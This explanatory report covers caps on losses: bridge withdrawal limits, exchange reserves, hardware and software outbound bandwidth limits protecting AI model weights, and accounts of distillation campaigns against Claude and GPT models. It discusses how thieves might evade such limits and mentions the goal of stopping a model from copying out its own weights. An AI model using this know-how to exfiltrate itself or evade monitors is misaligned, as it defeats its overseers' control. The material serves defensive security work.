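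A limit on the running total for the whole bridge would deal with repeated withdrawals. Suppose no more than $20 million could leave in any 60 minutes. With a 40-minute response, the thief could take at most $20 million, however many accounts were used. With the six-day response of 2022, the same limit would have allowed a loss of up to $2.9 billion, more than three times what the bridge held in 2024. When choosing the limit, the operators should therefore work out the possible loss by multiplying the flow they allow by the time they realistically need to notice and react.

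A shared limit can block honest customers, because one large customer or someone who only wants to cause trouble can use up the hour's allowance. Operators can reduce the problem by letting small withdrawals through and delaying large ones, but then they need some way to stop a thief from making thousands of small ones.

#### Small reserves and the Bybit theft

Cryptocurrency exchanges commonly limit losses from theft by keeping only a small reserve of coins online. They keep the rest in "cold" wallets, whose secret keys are stored off the internet and which often require several people to approve a transfer. If an exchange keeps 5% of its coins online, a thief who breaks into that reserve can take at most 5%, even if no one detects the theft in time. Taking only the day's uranium out of the vault works on the same principle.

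The weak point is the transfer that refills the online reserve. On 21 February 2025, staff at the exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer out of a cold wallet. The approval gave thieves control of the wallet, and they took about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Keeping the online reserve small offered no protection because the thieves stole directly from the larger reserve in the cold wallet.

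A cap on each refill might have helped, but only if the approval that moved the coins could not also remove the cap. Bybit could also have divided the coins among, say, 40 cold wallets of 10,000 ether each, so that a mistaken approval would expose only one of them. As with nuclear loads, dividing the coins would help much less if one weakness exposed them all, such as the same people approving every refill on the same compromised system.

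## Outbound bandwidth limits around model weights

The weights of a frontier AI model are far larger than its answers, which are typically a few kilobytes each. An outbound bandwidth limit can therefore let data leave fast enough to deliver the answers, but too slowly for a thief to copy the weights in a useful amount of time.

### How the limit works

A company that runs a large model keeps the weights on disk in a data centre and loads them into the memory of its AI chips. Each server needs the weights to run the model, so encrypting the file on disk gives little protection against a thief who controls a running server.

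The limit applies only to data going out, so prompts, documents and training data can come in at full speed. The model's answers have to go out, along with the logs and measurements that engineers use to keep the service working. Some legitimate transfers involve as much data as stealing the weights would, such as backing up a partly trained model or sending a new model to another data centre. The company has to keep these transfers inside the boundary or use a separate, closely guarded route, because a limit high enough to allow them would also allow a thief to take the weights.

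Engineers then send all other outbound traffic through one point and put the limiter there. The limiter only counts bytes, so disguising the stolen data doesn't help a thief. The limit has to cover every route out, so much of the work is finding forgotten connections, such as a maintenance line. This search is useful even apart from the limit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) how setting up a limit forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

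When traffic reaches the cap, the limiter holds the excess in a queue, and once the queue is full it discards data. Customers first notice slow answers and then errors. Staff need an alarm well before traffic reaches the cap, for example when total traffic passes 70% of it or one program starts sending much more than usual. They can then find the program responsible and stop it, although the cause will sometimes be legitimate demand for a popular new product. Anthropic says its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

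A patient thief may stay below the level that triggers the alarm, or staff may dismiss the alarm. The bandwidth cap still applies in either case, provided that the thief cannot change it. Anyone with administrator access can change a software limit, such as a firewall setting, and a thief who can already read the weights may well have that access.

A hardware limit is much harder to remove from a distance. The simplest kind is a link that physically cannot carry data faster than the limit. Another is a small separate device whose speed someone can change only in person, ideally with a colleague watching. Even a thief who controls every server inside cannot send data out faster than the hardware allows. Someone on the site could still replace the device, so the limit also depends on the locks and guards around it.

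### How long a theft would take

Let S be the size of the model, B the outbound limit per day and f the share of that limit the thief can use. The theft takes

T = S / (f × B)

days. If a 1 TB model sits behind a limit of 1 TB a day and the thief can use all of it, the theft takes one day. To make it take 100 days, the company has to cut the limit to 10 GB a day. That is about 0.93 Mbit/s, roughly the speed of home broadband in the early 2000s.

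Ten gigabytes is still a lot of text. Language models produce text in tokens, short chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. At 4 bytes per token, 10 GB holds 2.5 billion tokens.

| Outbound limit per day | Speed | Tokens of plain text per day | Time to steal 1 TB using all of it | Time using a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 93 Mbit/s | 250 billion | 1 day | 10 days |
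| 100 GB | 9.3 Mbit/s | 25 billion | 10 days | 100 days |
| 10 GB | 0.93 Mbit/s | 2.5 billion | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 1 GB | 0.093 Mbit/s | 250 million | 2.7 years | 27 years |

A thief who used the whole limit would cut off every customer, and the company would presumably notice within minutes. But assuming a small f for this reason means assuming that people watch the traffic closely, and the case for a hard cap is that it works even when they don't. The column for a thief who uses everything shows what the cap guarantees, and the last column shows what it might achieve if staff also watch the traffic.

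As with the Ronin bridge, the right limit depends on how quickly the defender reacts. If a company might take 60 days to discover a thief in its network and has a 600 GB model to protect, it needs a limit below 600/60 = 10 GB a day.

Such a limit could be practical if only a company's own employees use the model. With 2.5 billion tokens a day, a company could give each of 1,000 employees 2.5 million, far more than anyone could read. The limit would be far too low for a popular chatbot. In February 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 130 billion tokens, or half a terabyte of text, and AI companies have grown a great deal since then. Spreading the service over 50 data centres with a limit of 10 GB each wouldn't help, because a thief could take a different part of the weights file from each one.

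The figure of 4 bytes per token also covers only the text. Chat services often send an answer a few words at a time, and the addresses and formatting around each piece can easily take 200 bytes. If the service sends each token separately with that much overhead, 10 GB carries only about 50 million tokens. The company can avoid most of the overhead by sending only the text through the limiter and adding the rest on the other side.

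Receiving data also uses up some of the outbound limit, because computers on the internet normally confirm what they receive, often with one 40-byte message for every two full packets. A site that takes in 1 TB of training data this way sends out about 14 GB of confirmations, which exceeds a limit of 10 GB. Engineers can instead bring the data in over a one-way link that needs no confirmations, or carry it in on disks.

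### Spare capacity, pictures and smaller models

Traffic varies during the day, and a limit has to leave room for the busiest hours. Suppose users receive 6 GB a day, 3 GB of it during a four-hour peak and 3 GB over the other twenty hours. A fixed hourly limit then has to allow 0.75 GB an hour, or 18 GB a day. A thief could use the 12 GB that users leave free without slowing anyone down, and would have a 1 TB model in 83 days.

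Network engineers have a standard tool for this, called a token bucket (its tokens are unrelated to the ones in text). They give the link an allowance that builds up steadily, at 7 GB a day in this example, and let it save up to 2 GB of unused allowance for busy hours. Over any period of t days, the most that can leave is

2 + 7t gigabytes

With a bucket, customers still get their answers at peak times, but the spare capacity falls from 12 GB a day to about 1 GB. A thief who uses only the spare capacity needs nearly three years to take the weights. A thief willing to crowd out customers needs 143 days, compared with 56 under the plain speed limit. But a bucket needs a device that can count, which is more complicated than a slow wire and so gives attackers slightly more to target.

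Pictures and video are a bigger problem than busy hours. One picture can take 1 MB, the same as about 250,000 tokens of text, so a limit of 10 GB a day allows only 10,000 such pictures, or about four and a half hours of video at 5 Mbit/s. A company can put a separate image or video model behind its own boundary with a looser limit and keep its best text model under the tighter one. That is harder when one model produces both text and images or video.

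Researchers can need to move even more data. They study how a model works by recording the numbers it calculates as it processes text. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, represents each token by 7,168 numbers at each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, a full record takes about 870 KB per token, over 200,000 times the size of the text. Under a limit of 10 GB a day, researchers could move out the records for only about 8,500 words, so they have to work inside the boundary and take out only their conclusions.

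Smaller models also take less time to steal. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but anyone can look up the download size of an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the weights. The table uses five open-weight models released in 2025.

| Model | Developer | Number of weights | Approximate download | Time to copy at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 1,030 GB | 103 days |
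| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 690 GB | 69 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 594 GB | 59 days |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117 billion | 65 GB | 6.5 days |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21 billion | 14 GB | 1.4 days |

The two Kimi models have about the same number of weights, but Moonshot AI stored most of the later model's weights in half as many bits, which cut the time needed to steal it from 103 days to 59. A thief could shrink a model in the same way before sending it out. A limit that suits the largest model may also leave smaller ones in the same data centre nearly unprotected. For gpt-oss-20b to take 100 days to steal, the limit would have to be about 140 MB, or 35 million tokens, a day.

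A limit of 10 GB a day gives almost no protection to smaller secrets, such as a company's training code or the files that Ding took from Google.

### From a proposal to Anthropic's controls

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights strongly influenced this discussion. It sorted defences into five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
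| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Earlier that year Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had proposed upload limits as a defence against the theft of weights.

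When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had limited outbound bandwidth around the model's weights. The company was worried that the model might help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass casualties, so it applied a stricter set of rules called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. (Anthropic's levels are separate from RAND's.) The security measures included more than 100 new controls. Most followed established practice, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, but Anthropic called the outbound limits "preliminary" and "experimental". It expected to tighten them until even a thief who had broken into much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. It also saw them as preparation for keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection, if that became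 necessary.

Anthropic has not published the limits. Its February 2026 risk report describes them as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", which is a weaker claim than the goal the company had set nine months earlier. That description would fit a limit of 10 GB a day, which would delay the theft of a 3 TB model by 300 days, but also a limit of 1 TB a day, which would delay it by only three.

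According to the same report, the limits are also meant to stop the model from copying its own weights to an outside computer, since it would face the same cap as a human thief. Anthropic adds that employees who monitor outgoing traffic might notice a job sending an unusual amount of data. The company treats this as one of several obstacles and doesn't claim that any of them gives strong assurance alone.

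Also in February, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules that ASL-3 came from. Earlier versions listed required controls, an approach the company came to regard as too rigid. The new version relies more on public goals, which are not hard commitments, and on progress reports. One goal is to start "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong security. The outbound limits stayed, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to hold Anthropic to any particular version of them.

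Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, lists outbound limits first among ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. In the public version, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, and readers can't tell which six. Some secrecy is justified, because a thief who knew the cap and the alarm level would know exactly how slowly to copy the weights. But Anthropic could probably publish the minimum number of weeks it would take to steal its best model without helping thieves much, and this would tell the public more than the current description does.

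The August report also explains why pressure on these defences may grow. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects stricter customer checks and better protection against copying a model through its answers to make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. The company is also adding computing power from several suppliers, some with weaker security than others, and each new site adds routes by which the weights could leave.

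A limit on outgoing data protects against copying a model's weights, but not against unauthorized use of the model. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use several Claude models without permission, including one of the most capable. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for weeks. An outbound limiter would not have distinguished the contractors' traffic from any other customer's.

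Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from 31 August, reports that since April the company had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Engineers have to allow each connection deliberately, which makes a forgotten route less likely. The rule doesn't limit how much data an approved connection can carry, so a company also needs bandwidth limits. Anthropic also reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

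The post also contains a warning about relying on settings alone. In incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests because someone at an outside testing company had left internet access open by mistake. No one was trying to steal weights, but Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence. The same kind of mistake could remove a software limit on outgoing data, which is another reason to enforce the limit in hardware.

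### Can a cloud company steal the weights?

Anthropic runs Claude partly in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025, just after Microsoft became one of these providers, a critic argued publicly that this arrangement violated Anthropic's own security standard.

The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covers. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable skills, and "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic added the last exclusion about a week before it activated the standard.

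The critic argued that if a senior executive at one of the three cloud companies approved a theft, that company's staff could get unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude, and a competent team with that access could extract the weights. The critic added that the three companies are Anthropic's competitors or have close ties to its competitors, so their corporate espionage teams have the strongest motive. The critic concluded that Anthropic wasn't protected against a group it had promised to be protected against. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile in the next year, and cared more about whether Anthropic meant what its policy said.

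Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss individual partners. Another employee argued that people at a partner company can count as insiders, so the standard did not cover a theft backed by executives. He later clarified that he meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that the standard did cover staff who could only reach the machines. He thought Anthropic was well protected against those staff, but said that was not his judgement to make.

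Much of the argument was then about the word "insider", which the critic and the people he had consulted took to mean Anthropic's own staff. A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its employees can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of getting round such protections, and that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would still need to do.

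Nobody outside these companies can settle whether the protections would hold. The argument over definitions is also unsettled. In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still includes corporate espionage and still excludes insiders with access to the systems, but it doesn't say whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders.

For outbound limits, though, the critic's point holds on either reading. If a cloud company owns the building, the cables and the limiter, the limit restrains its customers, outside hackers and perhaps its junior staff, but not the company itself, which could widen the link or take out a disk. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty when a plant's operator is the thief. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, but it has to trust them or find some way to check.

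### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed public plan for an outbound limit comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 to work out how AI companies could reach RAND's highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's first draft as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. The outbound limit appears under control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration".

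The draft describes an isolated network with no connection to the internet. The network contains one or more Weight Enclaves, which hold the systems with direct access to the most sensitive models. The limit applies to data leaving an enclave for the rest of the isolated network, whereas a company that serves the public would put it elsewhere. A thief who got the weights past the limiter would still have to get them off the isolated network. Transfers above the limit have to travel on encrypted physical media.

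Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to enforce the limit, so that it works "even if attempts go undetected". They still ask for monitoring, counts of outgoing data, searches for hidden messages, and regular tests in which the organisation tries to get data out, but the limit is there in case all of these fail.

The draft states that the control depends on the models being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the organisation must use other controls. The assumption looks safe for a thousand researchers asking questions, given the arithmetic above. It is less safe for the draft's main use case, a company whose AI systems do most of its research. If those systems wrote a trillion tokens a day and all of it had to leave the enclave, the output would be 4 TB a day, four times the size of a 1 TB model.

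The draft suggests several ways to keep the output small. The company can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combine many results into a summary, or have the model inside the enclave send out only a general plan for less capable models outside to carry out. It can also move the systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. However, the draft allows only tested and signed software there, and as little of it as possible. Each system moved in saves bandwidth but gives an attacker another program to exploit.

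Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to set the limit according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects, so that theft is infeasible "within acceptable time scales". But their description of the attacker implies a rough figure. They want to stop an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. If such a group went unnoticed for three years, a limit of 10 GB a day would let it take a 1 TB model ten times over. The limit would have to be about 0.9 GB a day, or 230 million tokens, to protect the model for the full three years without any detection. A company could reasonably choose a higher limit if it also relied on detecting the attackers within a year, or on a three-year-old model no longer being worth stealing.

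A group with those resources might also bypass the network by bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery or picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off. The draft therefore protects the enclaves with shielded racks, controlled doors, a ban on wireless devices and strict vetting of staff. It treats a misaligned AI system that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves defences specific to that threat for later versions.

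The standard is not binding. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and the task force expects to revise it substantially. The acknowledgements include security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that being listed doesn't mean endorsing the contents. The aim is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. No company appears close. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and Anthropic quoted this in February 2026 to explain why it could not promise that level alone. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in August that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet reliably stop the most capable state attackers.

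### What laws and other companies require

Lawmakers have mostly asked AI companies to explain how they protect weights and let them choose the method. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that includes their security practices for stopping people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework, but neither law limits the amount or rate of outgoing data. To meet such requirements, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 that describes how it protects weights.

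The European Union comes closer to naming this control. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines they run on, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply. For unreleased weights, the code gives output rate limiting as an example of how to make it harder to extract data through software that can read the weights, but sets no specific rate. Limiting one piece of software also doesn't cap everything that leaves the site, because a thief could use a different route.

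Companies' own frameworks are similarly general, and neither Google DeepMind's nor OpenAI's specifies how much data may be moved. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) recommends protection at RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls for layered defences, restricted access and monitoring around its more dangerous models.

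A single legal limit in gigabytes would be a poor rule. At 10 GB a day, stealing Kimi K2 would take over three months, but stealing gpt-oss-20b would take only a day and a half, and the limit would shut down any large chatbot. A rule could instead set the minimum time that a theft must take and let each company work out its limit from the size of its smallest dangerous model. An inspector could check that limit by comparing the model's size with the capacity of every link out of the site. The capacity would be harder to verify than the size, because the inspector would have to be sure that the company had listed every link.

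## Copying a model through its answers

A company that sells access to a model has to give customers the model's answers, and a competitor who collects enough of them can train another model to behave similarly, which is called distillation. The model that produces the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Wildeford compares distillation to a restaurant owner ordering a rival's best dish hundreds of times to work out the recipe.

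An outbound bandwidth limit doesn't prevent distillation, because the copier receives the same kind of data as any other customer. If an average answer is 1,000 tokens, or about 4 KB, sixteen million answers total 64 GB, about as much text as OpenAI's customers received every three hours in early 2024. A limit low enough to stop the copier would also cut off honest customers.

Someone trying to copy a model through its answers gains something even if they get only some of the answers they planned to collect, just as a thief gains something from part of a bank's customer list. A cap on answers can therefore reduce the gain but not prevent it.

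### The campaigns that developers have reported

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the US House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI's claim that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

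Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which it accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so using the accounts broke its rules regardless of the questions asked.

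Later accusations involved larger numbers of exchanges. In a June letter to senators, Anthropic blamed people linked to Alibaba for 28.8 million, and Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* gives the dates as 22 April to 5 June. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic raised its count for Alibaba to more than 151 million between May and July. The periods overlap, so the two figures can't be added.

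OpenAI described a smaller operation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a statement of 30 September. The operators wanted the model's hidden reasoning, which it writes before its final answer. They got the model itself to reveal this reasoning, without breaking into a database or defeating the encryption. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports a peak of 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, with related activity from over 15,000 users.

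| Accused | Accuser | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Daily average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Anthropic | Announced in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Unknown (about 670 in all) |
| Alibaba | Anthropic | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba | Anthropic | Busiest day, May to July | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
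| Moonshot | Anthropic | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| People associated with Moonshot, at least in part | OpenAI | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 |

The developers made these attributions themselves, using account records that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic says it matched details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI is more cautious, saying it traced a core group of accounts to people associated with Moonshot but couldn't tell whether everyone involved worked together. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI didn't say how many attempts succeeded.

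The US government has since made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). This adds some weight to the earlier accusations, though the agencies presumably relied partly on what the developers told them. At least one detail looks wrong, because the agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

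Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of "Illicitly" Accessing AI Models*. When the White House made the same general charge in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

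### Multiplying a cap by the number of accounts

If the accusations are right, the copiers were splitting their requests much as groups of pseudoephedrine buyers split their purchases. A limit on each account then restricts the copier only as much as the supply of accounts does. With a cap of c exchanges a day on each of N accounts, collecting Q exchanges takes

T = Q / (N × c)

days. Suppose a copier wants 10 million exchanges and the cap is 200 a day. One account would take 137 years, but 5,000 accounts would take ten days. Cutting the cap to 20 would stretch this to 100 days, unless the copier opened another 45,000 accounts. It would also make the service useless to a programmer whose AI agent sends a request at every step of a job. The accounts in OpenAI's July case averaged two requests a day, which is below any cap that ordinary customers would accept.

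A company can instead link accounts that it thinks one organisation controls, and cap the group's running total. Suppose it allows the group 1,000 exchanges a day but fails to link u of the copier's accounts, which each keep their own daily allowance of 200. The copier can then make 1,000 + 200u exchanges a day.

| Share of the 5,000 accounts linked | Accounts missed | Exchanges per day | Time to collect 10 million |
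|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 days |
| 90% | 500 | 101,000 | 99 days |
| 99% | 50 | 11,000 | 2.5 years |
| All | 0 | 1,000 | 27 years |

A group cap greatly reduces the number of exchanges if nearly all the accounts are linked. Even when 99% of the accounts are linked, the fifty missed accounts supply ten-elevenths of the exchanges, so finding them matters more than tightening the group's cap.

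Anthropic looks for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical patterns of use. It also looks at the requests together, because each may seem harmless alone. Its example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

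Honest customers can look linked too. Three thousand students on one university network might send similar questions about the same coursework, and a group cap of 1,000 questions a day would allow each of them one question every three days. It therefore seems better to investigate a suspected link before applying the cap, although any copier would keep collecting answers in the meantime.

Banning accounts has a similar weakness, since Anthropic found that new accounts replaced the banned ones. If each account makes 200 exchanges a day and lasts five days, the copier gets 1,000 exchanges from each and needs 10,000 accounts over the whole campaign. Banning accounts after one day raises that to 50,000. Bans make copying more expensive but stop it only if accounts are hard to get. Evidently they are not very hard to get, since OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week,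 according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

#### Traffic that linking misses

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' questions to Claude, returned its answers as their own and kept some of the conversations for training. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic put the DeepSeek traffic at more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July. Real customers' questions are varied, so a search for repetitive prompts would probably miss them. One proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts also mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

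Copiers can do without accounts by buying records of honest users' conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some have done this. A query limit can't catch these buyers, because they never send a query.

Someone copying a model can also use several developers' models, or reach one model through several cloud companies. Each company then sees only part of the total, as pharmacies with separate logs do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, and the three US agencies want cloud companies and resellers to join in. Anthropic told senators that antitrust rules make sharing harder. Wider sharing would also give more companies data about customers who have done nothing wrong.

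### Checking identities and hiding the reasoning

Identity checks make each account harder to get. Anthropic has tightened them in the access programmes that copiers exploited most, which serve students, security researchers and start-ups. It may also ask for identification from accounts in restricted countries, according to Inc. Russia. Honest users lose some privacy and have to wait, and those without accepted documents may lose access. The checks also don't reveal what a customer intends. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's claim that MiniMax ran a proxy service through an undisclosed shell company, and such a company might well have genuine documents.

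Developers can also make each answer less useful for training. Anthropic, for example, now shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning by default. Experiments in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) suggest why this could matter. A small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 74.9% of a set of school maths problems after training on a teacher model's full reasoning, but only 6.1% after training on final answers alone. On harder problems, the figures were 44.2% and 10.4%. Part of the gap is probably because a student trained only on final answers learns to skip the working, and so loses skill it already had.

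Showing customers summaries instead of a model's exact reasoning protects the model less than these figures imply. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes training copies of one student model on coding and defensive security tasks. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what customers normally see, including summaries and the use of software tools. The first copy generally did better on hacking tests after the initial round of training. After further training, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), it led only when both copies could use the most computing power tested, and fell behind with less. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to limit what a student learns in some conditions, but a determined copier can still learn a lot from the visible output.

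The reasoning also has to stay hidden. In OpenAI's automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, 16,000 attempts would yield about 8,600 pieces of reasoning from the older model and 32 from the newer one. Attackers may find methods the tests did not include.

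O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for it and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. Losing that warning seems the most serious drawback, because an agent could do real damage before its final answer arrives. A summary helps only if it is accurate, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that summarising can introduce errors and leave out important steps.

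The US agencies also recommend that a company subtly alter its answers when it suspects copying. In the *Trace Rewriting* experiments, reworded reasoning cut the small student model's score on the school maths problems from 74.9% to 13.6%. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get misleading reasoning without knowing it, and so couldn't appeal as they could against a refusal.

### What the copier gets compared with a thief

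Unlike a thief who has the weights, someone copying a model through its answers has to start with another capable model, pay to train it further and question the original about every skill they want to copy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power is available for training.

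In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics contest. A much smaller Qwen model scored 72.6% after training on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1's help, but 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. Distillation thus closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the trial-and-error version and R1. It used a twentieth as many examples as the number of exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026. However, DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, and a contest score is weak evidence of skills that the examples did not cover.

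No comparably clear figure exists for the alleged copying of Claude or GPT models, because outsiders don't know how the accused companies used the answers or how good their models would have been without them. The White House memo claimed only that such products appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks", in the words of ASIS International. The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues that distillation helps Chinese developers remain fast followers. This fits Anthropic's report that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A copier has to keep collecting answers to keep up, which gives the defender repeated chances to interfere.

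For dangerous skills, it may not matter that the copy is somewhat weaker than the original. A student model can learn from harmless coding answers and still become better at hacking, without the safeguards that make the teacher model refuse. A thief with the teacher's weights could also train the refusals away, so in this respect copying a model through its answers can lead to the same harm as stealing its weights.

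### When distillation is normal practice

Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate". Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. They tolerate some training of less advanced systems on their models' answers, but object when competitors use distillation without permission to reproduce a leading model. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its own model. Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to use, so this is not equivalent to opening thousands of false accounts to collect a model's answers.

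Critics also point out that the accusers trained their own models on other people's work. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for more than $3 billion over song lyrics, and Anthropic argues that its use was fair. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* makes the same criticism. It weakens the companies' moral case more than their safety case, because a copied model without safeguards is equally dangerous no matter who owned the training text.

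It is also hard to tell from the requests whether the sender has permission to train a model on the answers. A shop that wants a small model to sort its customers' emails might ask a larger one to label 50,000 of them and explain each choice. Those requests would be repetitive, narrow and useful for training, like those from a competitor trying to copy the larger model.

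## Moving weights between sites and storing them in parts

A company that owns an AI model regularly sends the model's weights between sites. It may train the model in several data centres because no single site has enough electricity, and it may keep copies near its customers so that they get answers faster. Engineers also store backups in case of a fire, and cloud companies that run the model need their own copies.

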